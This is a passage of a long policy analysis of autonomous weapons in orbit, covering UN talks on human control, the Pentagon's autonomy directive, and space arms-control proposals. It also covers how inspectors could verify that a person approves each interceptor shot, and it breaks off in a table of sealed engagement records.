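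- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon

It is less clear how much of this survived in the adopted text. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the text still specifies how people exercise control and which measures support it. But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions, and Panama regretted the loss of some of the practical guidance on control. France said the text leaves out, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters.

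The text does not include a rule that only people may change the parameters. A government could therefore let an orbital defence's software raise its own level of automation when it detects many launches, and still claim to follow the text.

### Applying the text to an interceptor in orbit

Because interceptors target missiles, it is unclear whether they count as "lethal" weapons. Delegates argued about the word in September 2025, when draft wording covered damage to objects as well as harm to people, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. By January 2026 the chair, In den Bosch, had removed the passage defining "lethal" from the draft (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). He later explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do and on its effects. An interceptor able to break up a missile could also kill the crew of a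 rocket or a space station, so it probably counts as lethal.

A jammer is harder to classify because it seldom endangers anyone directly, and many governments would not call temporary interference with a satellite a use of force. If Victoria Samson is right that the weapons the United States disclosed in September are jammers, the new definition may not cover them.

Delegates seem to have given little thought to space. Nothing in the accounts of the text excludes it, but the UN's disarmament research institute presented a manual at the March session that apparently has no scenarios for orbit. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the manual has scenarios for air, land and sea.

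The connection with armed conflict is a bigger limitation. Human Rights Watch had welcomed draft wording that referred to "applicable international law", humanitarian law in particular. In den Bosch described the adopted requirement as serving compliance with the law "applicable in armed conflict", which sounds narrower. Many lawyers hold that a conflict between two states begins with the first use of force, so a real missile attack would bring that law into operation at once. A mistaken shot at a satellite launcher in peacetime might not, since many of the same lawyers think that a genuine mistake does not start an armed conflict. The UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty would still apply to such a shot, but the new paragraphs on human control might not, in the case where a human check would be most useful. (The requirements on testing and understanding a weapon would help earlier, because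 states have to meet them before any war.)

The elements also restrict the use of autonomous weapons more than their possession. The December draft included a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making or acquiring any that could not comply with humanitarian law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept treaty language such as "shall" and he thought "should" would weaken existing duties. The ABM Treaty and section 224 both applied at the development stage. A rule that applies only to use would let a state deploy large numbers of automatic interceptors in low orbit before discussing their settings.

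### Would the Red Cross limits permit it?

The Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions that would make the July draft stricter. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which does not cover mines meant for vehicles. Similarly, the ban would not cover an interceptor triggered by the heat of a rocket, even if the rocket carried astronauts.

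The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves. The Red Cross gives missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that is carrying soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

The Red Cross would permit an automatic interceptor in principle, because an ICBM in flight is a military objective by nature, but it would probably not permit the fastest version. An interceptor launched 45 seconds after a rocket ignites leaves before anyone can tell whether the rocket is a missile or a satellite launcher, so its operator is not restricting it to missiles. The operator could comply by waiting longer, by covering only launch sites that no civilian rocket uses, or perhaps by calling off the interceptor in flight if the rocket's trajectory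 shows that it is not a missile.

The proposal would rule out much more in the defence of satellites. A military reconnaissance satellite is a military objective by nature. A commercial satellite whose operator sells pictures to an army is a target only because of how the army uses it, so a weapon could not attack it automatically. A bodyguard satellite would break the rule if it fired at every craft within 50 kilometres, since some may be harmless, but not if it fired after a person had identified the craft. Automatic evasion would be unaffected because it uses no weapon.

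The July draft also prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the Red Cross wanted to keep that rule. This is a problem for boost-phase defence, because a hit may stop the engines and leave the warhead flying. If the missile is moving at 6 kilometres a second and gaining 50 metres a second every second, then by a rough calculation each extra second of burning carries the warhead more than 100 kilometres farther. A commander who signs an order hours earlier cannot know which second the interceptor will hit, and so cannot know which country the warhead would fall on. The effect is just as hard to anticipate even if the defender answers the moral objection well, by saying that the warhead belongs to the attacker and would otherwise have landed on a city.

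### Harm to civilians and the danger of escalation

Some critics think the CCW is the wrong place to deal with orbital weapons, because its talks are about harm to civilians and the main danger in orbit is an unintended war. They are largely right about the mandate. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. A shot at an uncrewed military satellite could meet all these requirements and still lead to a nuclear exchange. Lawyers assessing proportionality weigh the civilian harm expected from the attack itself and do not usually count what the enemy might do in reply.

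Diplomats and writers on autonomous weapons have worried about escalation for years. In 2023 a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution that expressed concern about regional and international stability, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Klare (2019) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that swarms of American drones searching for missile submarines or mobile launchers might frighten Russia or China into firing their missiles before they lost them. Automatic weapons close to an early-warning satellite could create the same pressure to fire first, because the satellite's owner might fear losing its view of an attack.

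Some of the draft measures on control would help limit escalation, although they were meant to protect civilians. If two automatic satellites triggered each other's defences, a limit on the number of engagements would end the exchange after a few shots, and an off switch would let either government end it sooner. Neither measure would prevent the first shot, which may be enough to start a war. To prevent it, the text would need measures such as an agreed distance at which approaching craft must stop, which humanitarian law has no particular reason to include.

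Other UN texts address parts of the problem. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, France and Britain against. This does not cover an interceptor without a nuclear warhead. On the same day the Assembly adopted a resolution against an arms race in space, by 177 votes to 2, which calls for peaceful use of space and compliance with treaties (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Separate UN texts thus cover military AI, nuclear command and space, but none appears to require a human decision before a conventional weapon fires in orbit.

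### The Pentagon's own rule

A US orbital weapon has to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's order on autonomy in weapons. The first edition, issued in 2012, required weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Klare quotes it. The 2023 edition kept the phrase.

Neither edition defines "appropriate". American officials have explained that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the setting and the mission, and that a person need not approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, and with what settings. This is hard to object to for a gun defending a ship against missiles five seconds away. But the same flexibility makes it hard to say what would put an orbital defence in violation of the directive. A standing order to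 fire on any ICBM would presumably comply if senior officials judged it appropriate.

The directive's main safeguard is review by senior officials. Under the 2023 edition, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second review before it enters service, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The directive does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon outright.

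The 2023 edition of the directive exempts four kinds of weapons from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. The second is supervised weapons that protect installations or crewed platforms in their immediate area against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Phalanx and Patriot. The third is supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons in these two supervised categories may select only objects as targets, not people. The fourth is weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some jammers.

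An interceptor that protects American cities by hitting a rocket over North Korea is not defending its immediate area, so it would need the senior review. Guetlein's adjustable system would not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons either, because it would have an automatic setting.

A bodyguard satellite is more likely to be exempt from review. It carries no people, so the exemption for crewed platforms does not apply, but the one for uncrewed "vehicles" might. Engineers routinely call satellites space vehicles, and the exemption is not limited to air, land or sea, although its drafters were probably thinking of drones and robotic boats. Operators would still have to supervise the weapon, and they could not do so during the long periods when a satellite in low orbit is out of contact with its ground station. The Pentagon would have to use relay satellites or lock the weapon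 whenever the link was down.

The directive would exempt an automatic jammer from senior review even if no human supervised it. If the American weapons now in orbit are jammers, the directive may not have required any senior official to review their autonomy, though officials may well have done so anyway because the programme is so sensitive.

The directive is also easier to change than a statute, because a secretary of defence can revise it without asking Congress, and might want to under pressure from a rival's weapons. Klare cites a 2018 warning by the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, that enemy systems might compel the US military to develop fully autonomous weapons. In that case the directive would require approval from the right officials, and only section 224 would block an automatic boost-phase defence.

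### Is an order given in advance a form of control?

Much of the disagreement in Geneva is about when a person has to exercise control. In den Bosch asked delegates in 2025 whether they accepted that people could sometimes do so "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. After the text was adopted in 2026, Italy's delegate said it recognized judgment and control exercised "directly or indirectly". Earlier that week, Türkiye had gone further and put on record its understanding that the text permits autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorized beforehand, including for self-protection. No other delegation took the floor to dispute this, though many would probably not have put it that way.

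Supporters of advance authorization argue that people think better when they have time. Air-defence crews in a hurry have tended to accept the machine's recommendations, but officials who write the rule months earlier can consult lawyers, intelligence analysts and allies. They can also rehearse the rule, as Gopalaswamy and Dant want. If the system fires at weather rockets in thousands of simulated launches, officials can correct the rule.

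The Australian researcher Kate Devitt has proposed a formal "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record, while still well, which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would similarly record what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for human decisions, and would accept responsibility for it. This would make it harder for people to shift the blame after an accident.

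A doctor who reads a patient's advance directive at the bedside can see whether the situation is the one the patient imagined. If the patient refused a ventilator while thinking of a terminal illness, and now needs one for two days after an accident, the doctor can notice the difference. An interceptor applies its order as written, and nobody can judge whether the order fits the situation unless a supervisor can still call off the shot.

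Opponents say that the person who signs the order has approved only a description of targets and has not judged the particular rocket that the interceptor destroys. Klare makes a similar point about drones sent to attack anything that fits a specified appearance. A person is involved in launching them, but "no human is ordering the specific lethal attack". Humanitarian law supports this objection because it requires an attacker to verify each target and to call off the attack on it if it turns out to be civilian.

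Unforeseen situations are another problem. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in 2016, in a passage quoted by Klare, that people understand unforeseen behaviour in ways that machines programmed in advance cannot. They were writing about soldiers who face other people. The argument is weaker for a missile defence than for an infantry robot, because a rocket has no face or gestures to interpret. But it still applies to the people who launch the rocket, since a rule can cover only the facts about them that its writers thought to list.

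Both sides have a point, partly because they mean different things by control. A signed order provides control if that means an identifiable person set the limits and answers for the result. If control means that somebody judged the actual event, whether an order provides it depends on how much the signer could know about the events it would cover, which varies widely between orders.

In the earlier illustration, 100 civilian rockets a year pass through the defended regions. A standing order that lasts a year therefore covers about 100 harmless rockets, and the officer who signs it can't name most of them because they haven't been scheduled yet. An order that lasts twelve hours covers 0.14 on average. If launches are spread randomly, about seven in eight of these short orders will cover none. For the rest, the officer can usually look up the launch, check the payload and exclude that rocket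 by its launch site and time. The machine behaves the same way under both orders, but under the short one the officer knows about nearly every rocket that is supposed to fly, so an unexplained one is suspicious.

So a short order limited to one region deserves to count as at least a weak form of human control if the person who signs it has checked the launch schedule and the state of the crisis. A year-long order to fire on anything that resembles an ICBM does not, however carefully officials rehearsed it. Being able to call off the interceptor in flight would strengthen human control under the short order and might provide some under the year-long one.

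Short orders offer no protection against a surprise attack, since nobody will have signed one that day. A government worried about this could have an officer sign a new order every twelve hours, all year. The officer would then sign 730 orders a year, nearly all on days when nothing happens, and might well stop checking the schedule after a few months.

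## Proposals to ban or limit weapons in space

A ban on weapons in orbit would remove the need for anyone to sign orders to fire them. The ABM Treaty did this for missile interceptors until 2002 by keeping them out of orbit. Russia and China have proposed a treaty that would ban placing any weapons in space, including interceptors. The United States and most of its allies prefer limits on what states do in space, such as a ban on tests that scatter debris.

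None of the main proposals mentions autonomy. If states kept to a complete ban, they would not need rules on human control of orbital weapons. Under partial limits, they would still need most of those rules, and a cap on the number of interceptors could give commanders another reason to let the interceptors fire automatically.

### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

In 2008, Russia and China submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. States that joined the treaty would promise not to place weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects. Russia and China revised the draft in 2014, but the Conference has never begun negotiating it.

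The 2014 text defines a weapon in outer space as a space object, or part of one, produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground. A weapon counts as placed in space if it completes at least one orbit, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently.

This definition covers Golden Dome's interceptors whether or not a person approves each shot, because it depends on a device's purpose. It also covers armed bodyguard satellites. An orbital jammer would probably qualify too, since its purpose is to disrupt. The draft could therefore apply to the American weapons disclosed in September 2026 even if they only jam. It seems to have no procedure for removing weapons already in orbit.

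A definition based on purpose is easy to get around, because a satellite built for repairs can also seize a working satellite. Russia could sign the draft treaty and keep its Nivelir satellites in orbit by continuing to describe them as observers. The draft also would not restrict software that let them ram another satellite without an order from the ground.

The draft also lets states build, deploy and test ground-launched missiles that can hit satellites, because such missiles never complete an orbit. Ground-based missile defences remain lawful for the same reason. A party could not fire at another party's satellite except in self-defence, a right the draft preserves. The 2008 version treated even temporary disruption of a satellite as a use of force. The 2014 revision refers to intentional damage, so it may permit jamming from the ground.

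### American objections and the authors' replies

The United States rejected both versions. It objected that the draft would not cover ground-based anti-satellite missiles, such as the one China used to destroy its own weather satellite in 2007. It also pointed out that a state could develop orbital weapons, store them on the ground and launch them soon after leaving the treaty. The draft also contains no verification measures, though it allows for some to be added later in a protocol.

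Russia and China published replies in 2009 and 2015. They argued that the ban on force already covers ground-based missiles, since it forbids using them against a satellite. They regarded a ban on research or on the missiles themselves as impractical, because other rockets use much of the same technology. They agreed that verification would be useful but expected it to be difficult and expensive, and they did not want to delay a treaty for it. They noted that the Outer Space Treaty has no elaborate verification system either.

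The reply on ground-based missiles is weak because other states can see whether a country has given up a missile, but can't know whether it will keep a promise not to fire one until a crisis comes. Still, the American objection is a better argument for widening the treaty than for having none, and the United States has not offered a binding text of its own. A wider ban would be awkward for the United States too, because one of its ship-based missile defence interceptors destroyed a satellite in 2008.

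Russia also promotes a simpler political promise not to be the first to place weapons in space. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, 37 countries now belong to this initiative. Its obvious flaw is that the promise lapses once another state has gone first. Since the American announcement in September 2026, any of the 37 could argue that this has happened. The United States would answer that Russia's own orbital weapons came earlier. The promise also contains no rule on how a state may operate its weapons once they are in orbit.

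### The pledge against destructive tests

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its old satellites, Cosmos 1408, and created more than 1,500 trackable fragments. In April 2022 US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight to their target. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. More than thirty other countries have since made the pledge.

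The pledge covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. A state may still develop such missiles, keep them and fire them in a war. It may also test one by sending it past a satellite at a safe distance, and its engineers would learn much of what they wanted to know. A state could even destroy a satellite with a weapon already in orbit without breaking the letter of the pledge, though the debris would defeat the pledge's purpose.

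The pledge would therefore not restrict the operation of an automatic interceptor or an armed satellite. If the custom of avoiding debris spread to weapons in orbit, engineers might have to judge the targeting software of automatic weapons from simulations and near misses, and put the weapons into service with less evidence that they worked.

The pledge's main advantage is that anyone with a good radar can detect a violation, while checking compliance with the draft treaty would require other states to establish a satellite's purpose, which its owner may be hiding.

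Other limits on behaviour could do more for human control, because they give people time to decide. If visiting craft had to stop at an agreed distance from a satellite, such as the 5 kilometres in the earlier example, its owner would have less reason to arm it with automatic weapons. No rule of behaviour would slow a missile attack in the same way, but reliable notice of civilian launches would make harmless rockets easier to recognize.

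### The UN working group and the votes

Russia and its supporters generally want a binding ban on weapons in space, while Western governments want norms of responsible behaviour. This disagreement led the General Assembly's disarmament committee to approve two rival working groups on space in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Consensus Scuttled in First Committee over Two Competing Draft Resolutions*. A year later the committee voted 168 to 2 to replace them with one group on preventing an arms race in space. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* lists Russia and Nicaragua as the opponents and China among the nine that abstained. The group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China can each block its recommendations.

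UNODA's calendar gives the group two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028. The first session got stuck in old disputes, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only*. After the July 2025 session, Canadian space security specialist Jessica West and a co-author saw "only cautious progress". They criticized the silence on key threats and the limits on civil society participation, but thought the 2026 agenda offered a chance to discuss substance.

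The group met again from 6 to 10 July 2026, with another session due later in the year. According to its space agency PhilSA, the Philippines spoke of "operational and technological measures" of self-restraint. This could include a lock that stops a satellite from firing without a person's approval, although nothing suggests the delegates meant this.

Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) proposes voluntary measures and does not mention autonomy, but some of the measures would help the people or software guarding a satellite. States would give notice of launches, manoeuvres and close approaches where they could, and would not approach another country's satellite without its consent. An unannounced approach would then be more suspicious than it is today.

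The foundation also suggests that states use the UN register of space objects to mark satellites that provide essential civilian or humanitarian services. This is one of the few proposals that software could apply directly, because an armed satellite's software could include a list of objects it must never attack. A government might abuse the list by marking a military satellite as civilian. The list would not protect a satellite during launch, since states normally register satellites afterwards.

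Votes in the General Assembly show a firm division between the two camps. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, to back a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space and to urge work on the Russian-Chinese draft treaty, according to the United Nations. Western states made up most of the opposition. A resolution on responsible behaviour had much wider support in committee in 2024, passing by 166 votes to 8, but Russia and China voted against it. In 2025 Britain asked only that the Assembly put the subject on the next year's agenda, in the UN General Assembly draft decision *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours* (2025).

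The United States has begun opposing resolutions that it used to let pass. In 2024 the committee approved the general resolution against an arms race in space without a vote. The next year the United States requested a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will, and only the United States and Israel opposed the resolution in the Assembly. The Assembly also adopted a Russian resolution on voluntary transparency in space by 173 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Ukraine against.

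Russia raised the subject again on 21 October 2026, when its delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, asked states to accept obligations under both national and international law prohibiting weapons in space and the use of force against or from space objects. In a joint statement reported by Vesti, a Russian state outlet, Russia and Belarus cited Golden Dome as a reason for concern.

A 2024 resolution suggests a possible compromise. It reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and envisaged a mix of binding obligations and political commitments, with effective verification, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. It passed by 167 votes to 4, with Russia voting against it and China abstaining.

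### Autonomous anti-satellite weapons as a category

Anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons are usually classified by how they do damage, whether by collision, directed energy, electronic interference or cyberattack. Ricci Bitti, unusually, adds a category based on autonomy, "Autonomous ASAT", for systems that can engage automatically and operate outside direct human control. He calls such systems "still experimental" and does not identify any that a state has fielded.

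The category is useful because it includes weapons that existing proposals treat separately. A ground-launched missile, an armed satellite and a laser could all belong to it if their software selected the target and fired. It would also include ground-based weapons of this kind that the Russian-Chinese draft permits.

Its boundary is less clear. Ricci Bitti leaves open how much a system may do by itself before it belongs in the category, and he treats a human in the loop and a human on the loop as part of that question. If the test is whether a weapon can fire without a person, as in the definition from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the category includes any system with an automatic setting. Under a test based on how operators use the weapon, the same satellite could enter and leave the category several times a day. A missile defence interceptor might not belong unless it could also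 hit satellites, though most could.

Most of the remedies Ricci Bitti describes in detail are about damage to the space environment. He wants states to assess the environmental effects of anti-satellite launches, obey binding standards on debris and contribute to a compensation fund. These measures would make some attacks more expensive but would not put a person in charge of them. He also calls for a liability regime for automated operations in orbit and agreed limits on "lethal autonomy". Both address the lack of human control directly, but he does not draft either.

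A workable rule would probably have to be more specific. For instance, states could forbid automatic attacks on satellites but allow automatic evasion and automatic fire at an object about to hit a satellite. Such a rule would not require a general ban on space weapons or agreement on which satellites are weapons.

### A limit on numbers could encourage automatic fire

Arms control treaties often cap a weapon instead of banning it, and the United States might accept a cap on interceptors more readily than a ban. But a cap could leave a commander with so few interceptors in range that they could not risk waiting before firing.

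Suppose a treaty limited a constellation to the size needed to keep an average of two interceptors within reach of a rising missile if they fire automatically after 45 seconds. With the geometry and the 120 seconds of flight used earlier, waiting 30 seconds for a human decision would reduce the average to 1.1, and waiting a minute would reduce it to 0.5. A government limited to a constellation of that size would have to give up much of its protection or remove people from the decision. With five times as many interceptors, it could wait a minute and still have an average of 2.5 within reach.

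Negotiators who wanted both fewer weapons and human control would have to cap the number of interceptors and also require a human to decide whether each one fires. A cap alone would reduce the number of interceptors but might make each one more likely to fire automatically.

### Deterrence, access to space and the case for defence

The best-known argument against orbital interceptors is that they threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Suppose a defence could stop 40 missiles. If Russia launched all of its roughly 330 ICBMs at once, about 290 would get through. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 90 per cent of them, only 33 would be left, and the defence could in theory stop them all. Russia might therefore see the defence as preparation for an American first strike, even though it would be almost useless against a Russian one. Russia also has nuclear missiles on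 submarines, so the danger to its deterrent is smaller than this example suggests, but military planners tend to assume the worst.

Russia could respond by building more missiles, or by preparing to launch them sooner after a warning, which would leave Russian officials less time to find out whether the warning was false. The United States might therefore weaken human control over the weapons aimed at it, even if it kept human control over its own interceptors.

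*Freedom in outer space at risk*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, compares a fleet of orbital interceptors to armed barriers across the oceans. It warns mainly that the fleet's owners could prevent rivals from launching satellites or close off parts of space, but it also expects more accidents and pre-emptive attacks, as well as long-lasting debris. The comparison with the sea partly weakens its case, since warships have sailed among merchant ships for centuries without ending trade. The argument about debris is also weaker for boost-phase interception than for attacks on satellites, because most fragments of a missile that has not reached orbital speed would fall back to Earth within an hour.

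The worry about launches is more serious, and it applies even if the system's owner is not hostile. If an automatic defence fired at any rocket whose launch no government had announced, every country within its reach would in practice have to notify the United States before launching a satellite. A country that refused, or whose notice went astray as Norway's did in 1995, would risk losing its rocket.

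Supporters of missile defence point out that no treaty in force forbids non-nuclear interceptors. They also argue that the threat is growing whatever the United States does, because Russia and China are building new missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Without defences, they say, cities are left open to attack and must rely on an enemy's fear of retaliation. Ronald Reagan made this moral case in 1983, when he asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. The threat of retaliation also cannot stop a missile launched by accident, and it may not deter a leader who expects to lose power anyway.

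A missile defence could give a president more time to think. If it destroyed a single missile heading for an American city, the president could spend days finding out whether the launch was deliberate. Without a defence, the president could only choose how to respond to the city's destruction.

The legal scholar David Koplow, in *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, accepts that deterrence is essential but argues that it works less well in space than among nuclear powers. The United States depends on satellites more than its rivals do, so an exchange of attacks on satellites would hurt it more. He wants to pair deterrence with arms control, as governments did for nuclear weapons, and criticizes administrations of both parties for refusing even modest steps. His argument is most persuasive for attacks on satellites and less so as an answer to people who want interceptors because they fear a North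 Korean missile.

Supporters of space-based missile defence have a much stronger case for a shield against North Korea than for one against Russia or China, because a defence against a few missiles is less of a threat to a large arsenal. But a constellation large enough to allow time for human approval before firing at a North Korean missile would look to Russia and China much more like a shield against them.

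States could ease this conflict by limiting the tilt of the orbits as well as the number of interceptors. Interceptors in orbits tilted 42 degrees from the equator would never pass north of 42 degrees latitude. With a reach of 500 kilometres, they could cover all of North Korea but not most of Russia's missile fields, which lie north of 50 degrees. Other countries could verify the limit by tracking the satellites. The limit would not reassure China, however, because its newest missile silos are at about the same latitude as North Korea.

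## How an inspector could tell that a human decides

A rule that a person must approve each shot is much harder to check than a limit on the tilt of interceptors' orbits, which anyone with a good radar can check. An interceptor looks the same and follows the same path whether it waits for an officer or fires by itself. The most developed proposal would have states seal a record of every engagement as it happens and open it later if somebody complains. Such a record could show that an officer approved a shot, but not that the officer thought about it. It also couldn't stop a government from switching to automatic fire in a crisis.

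The lack of verification was one reason the United States rejected the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. The 2020 US National Space Policy requires arms control proposals for space to be equitable and effectively verifiable (Gleason, 2024). According to *Eyes on the Sky* (Porras, 2019), effective verification means detecting a militarily meaningful violation in time to deny the violator its benefits. This standard is hard to meet for the setting that determines whether a human decides, because an operator can change it in a second.

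### Four things to verify

An inspector might want to know whether a weapon is in orbit, what it can do, which control mode it is in, or who decided a past engagement. The control mode sets whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.

If a new American satellite passed over China, Chinese radars would probably find it within days. Over some months, its shape and manoeuvres might suggest that it carries interceptors. Its appearance and orbit would not show whether its software waits for an officer's order before firing. If it destroyed a Chinese rocket, China would soon know that the rocket was lost but might never learn who, if anyone, had ordered the shot.

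Silverstein's *Verifying Compliance* draws five practices from earlier agreements: national reporting, on-site inspection, technical means such as satellites, data from third parties, and institutions that enforce the rules. Each can help establish that a weapon exists, but they are much less useful for checking its software.

### What sensors and inspectors can see

States have long been able to count large weapons from a distance. Around 1960 the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have 140 to 200 ICBMs, but photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, lowered the estimate to 10 to 25, as Ancona (2025) recounts in *"Astropolitics" and weaponisation of space*. Satellites are in one way easier to count than missiles, because their owners cannot hide them in buildings.

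The US military tracks more than 23,000 objects in orbit larger than 10 centimetres, according to *Constant Vigilance*, a 2023 study by Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The US military learned of India's 2019 anti-satellite test almost at once. But no network can follow every object all the time, and small satellites and large constellations are especially difficult to track. Tracking also reveals little about jammers or cyberattacks.

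Finding out what a satellite can do usually requires a closer look. Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985), written for the Canadian foreign ministry, examined the idea of using a satellite to inspect other satellites from space. A companion design, PAXSAT B, would have counted tanks and other equipment on the ground. Dorn's *PAXSAT* (1987) reports that the inspection satellite would have needed visible, infrared, multispectral and radar sensors. The engineers concluded that countries other than the superpowers could build it, and that it could identify a satellite's type with "considerable certainty".

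Canada never built PAXSAT, and the idea would be harder to implement today. By June 2025 there were nearly 14,000 commercial and military objects in orbit, according to Ancona. One inspection satellite could not visit many of them, because tilting a low orbit by 10 degrees means changing velocity by about 1.3 kilometres a second, which is more than many small satellites can manage. It could fly past satellites in other orbits, but often at several kilometres a second, which would leave only a moment to photograph them. If it came close enough to take good photographs, the target's owner might mistake it for a co-orbital weapon.

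Even a clear photograph may not show what a satellite is for. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), another UNIDIR study, describes how an owner could plausibly present a jammer as a powerful communications payload, a laser as an experimental terminal for deep-space communications, or a kill vehicle as an inspection satellite.

In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would examine satellites before launch. Inspectors on the ground could get much closer to a satellite than any telescope, but Patton and Podvig think such inspections would be impractical and ineffective. Companies now build satellites quickly and mount them on rockets shortly before launch, and owners would worry about revealing secrets. A satellite's functions can also change in orbit, because its owner could replace the software by radio even after an inspector had read every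 line of it.

Inspections under the START treaties worked better because inspectors had only narrow questions to answer. Under New START, inspectors confirming that a silo was empty first checked its coordinates with satellite navigation. Their hosts then opened the door, and the inspectors looked in from a distance. They could see whether the silo held a missile, but they learned very little else.

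The treaties also provided for an exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits to engineers during a test flight. The 1991 START treaty had a separate protocol on telemetry. According to Azcárate Ortega and colleagues, the two countries exchanged telemetry only once a year under New START.

Telemetry exchange is the closest precedent for checking human control, because telemetry records what a machine did and when. If states shared telemetry from interceptor tests, a rival could see whether the engine started before or after an approval arrived. The data would only cover the test, and the interceptor's owner could still choose a different setting in a war. The United States and Russia exchanged missile telemetry under New START, but they stopped all verification under the treaty well before it expired.

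### Why the control mode is hardest

Under General Guetlein's adjustable automation, an operator could switch an interceptor to automatic fire with a short radio command and switch it back before an inspector arrived.

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. They warn that if a weapon can already find and track targets and needs only a person's signal to attack, making it fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no such option, and think governments would find the attempt far too intrusive.

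Even full access to the code would not let inspectors confirm that a human decides. They could overlook a rarely used branch in a large program, and they would also have to establish that the code they read is the code in orbit. A system might also openly include an option to fire automatically, which operators could turn on by changing one line in a settings file.

Outsiders can learn something from how a government makes its decisions. Patton and Podvig point out that independent observers can be certain the United States has removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, because US military planning is open. They are less confident about Russia, which made the same pledge. Anyone can read section 224 and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but China publishes much less about its weapons. A treaty that relied on public documents would therefore constrain the more open country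 more, and the United States might consider that unfair.

### Sealed records, step by step

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking each use of a weapon afterwards, rather than proving in advance that it cannot fire without a human decision. The state would keep detailed records of every engagement. A treaty organization would hold a code for each record that would not reveal the record's contents but would show if anyone changed it later.

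That code is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A public formula turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or find a second file that gives the same string.

A digital signature shows whose key signed a file. An officer carries a device containing a secret number, the key, and everyone else has a matching public number. The device combines the secret number with the file's fingerprint to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public number to check that the device signed the file and that nobody has altered the file since, but the check doesn't show who was holding the device.

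The 2013 proposal covers records of engagements. A fuller scheme would also cover the weapon's software and firing rules, so that inspectors could compare a shot with the rules in force at the time. Before launch, the state would give the treaty organization digital fingerprints of its interceptor software and of the file that lists the regions, waiting times and officers authorized to approve a shot. The state would keep the files themselves and deposit new fingerprints whenever engineers changed either.

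It would first have to add a long random number to each file. Otherwise, a rival could fingerprint every plausible set of firing rules, of which there may be only a few thousand, and look for a match. Patton and Podvig use the same precaution in a scheme for showing that missile silos are empty. Their printed example uses ten-digit random numbers and shortens each fingerprint to eight characters. These lengths are fine for illustration but would be much too short in practice, because a fast computer could try all the possibilities in minutes.

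Two devices would record the engagement, one on the officer's console and one on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call them "glass boxes" because their design would be public. For the North Korean missile in the earlier example, and an officer who takes 30 seconds to decide, the sequence might be as follows.

| Seconds after the rocket ignites | Event | What the glass boxes store |
| --- | --- | --- |
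| 45 | Software shows the officer a firing solution | Nothing yet |
| 75 | The officer approves the shot | Console: the time and a fingerprint of the engagement record |
| 76 | The interceptor's engine starts | Interceptor: the time and a fingerprint of its own data |
| 77 | The console sends its fingerprint to the interceptor | Interceptor: the console's fingerprint, which shows that the two were in contact |

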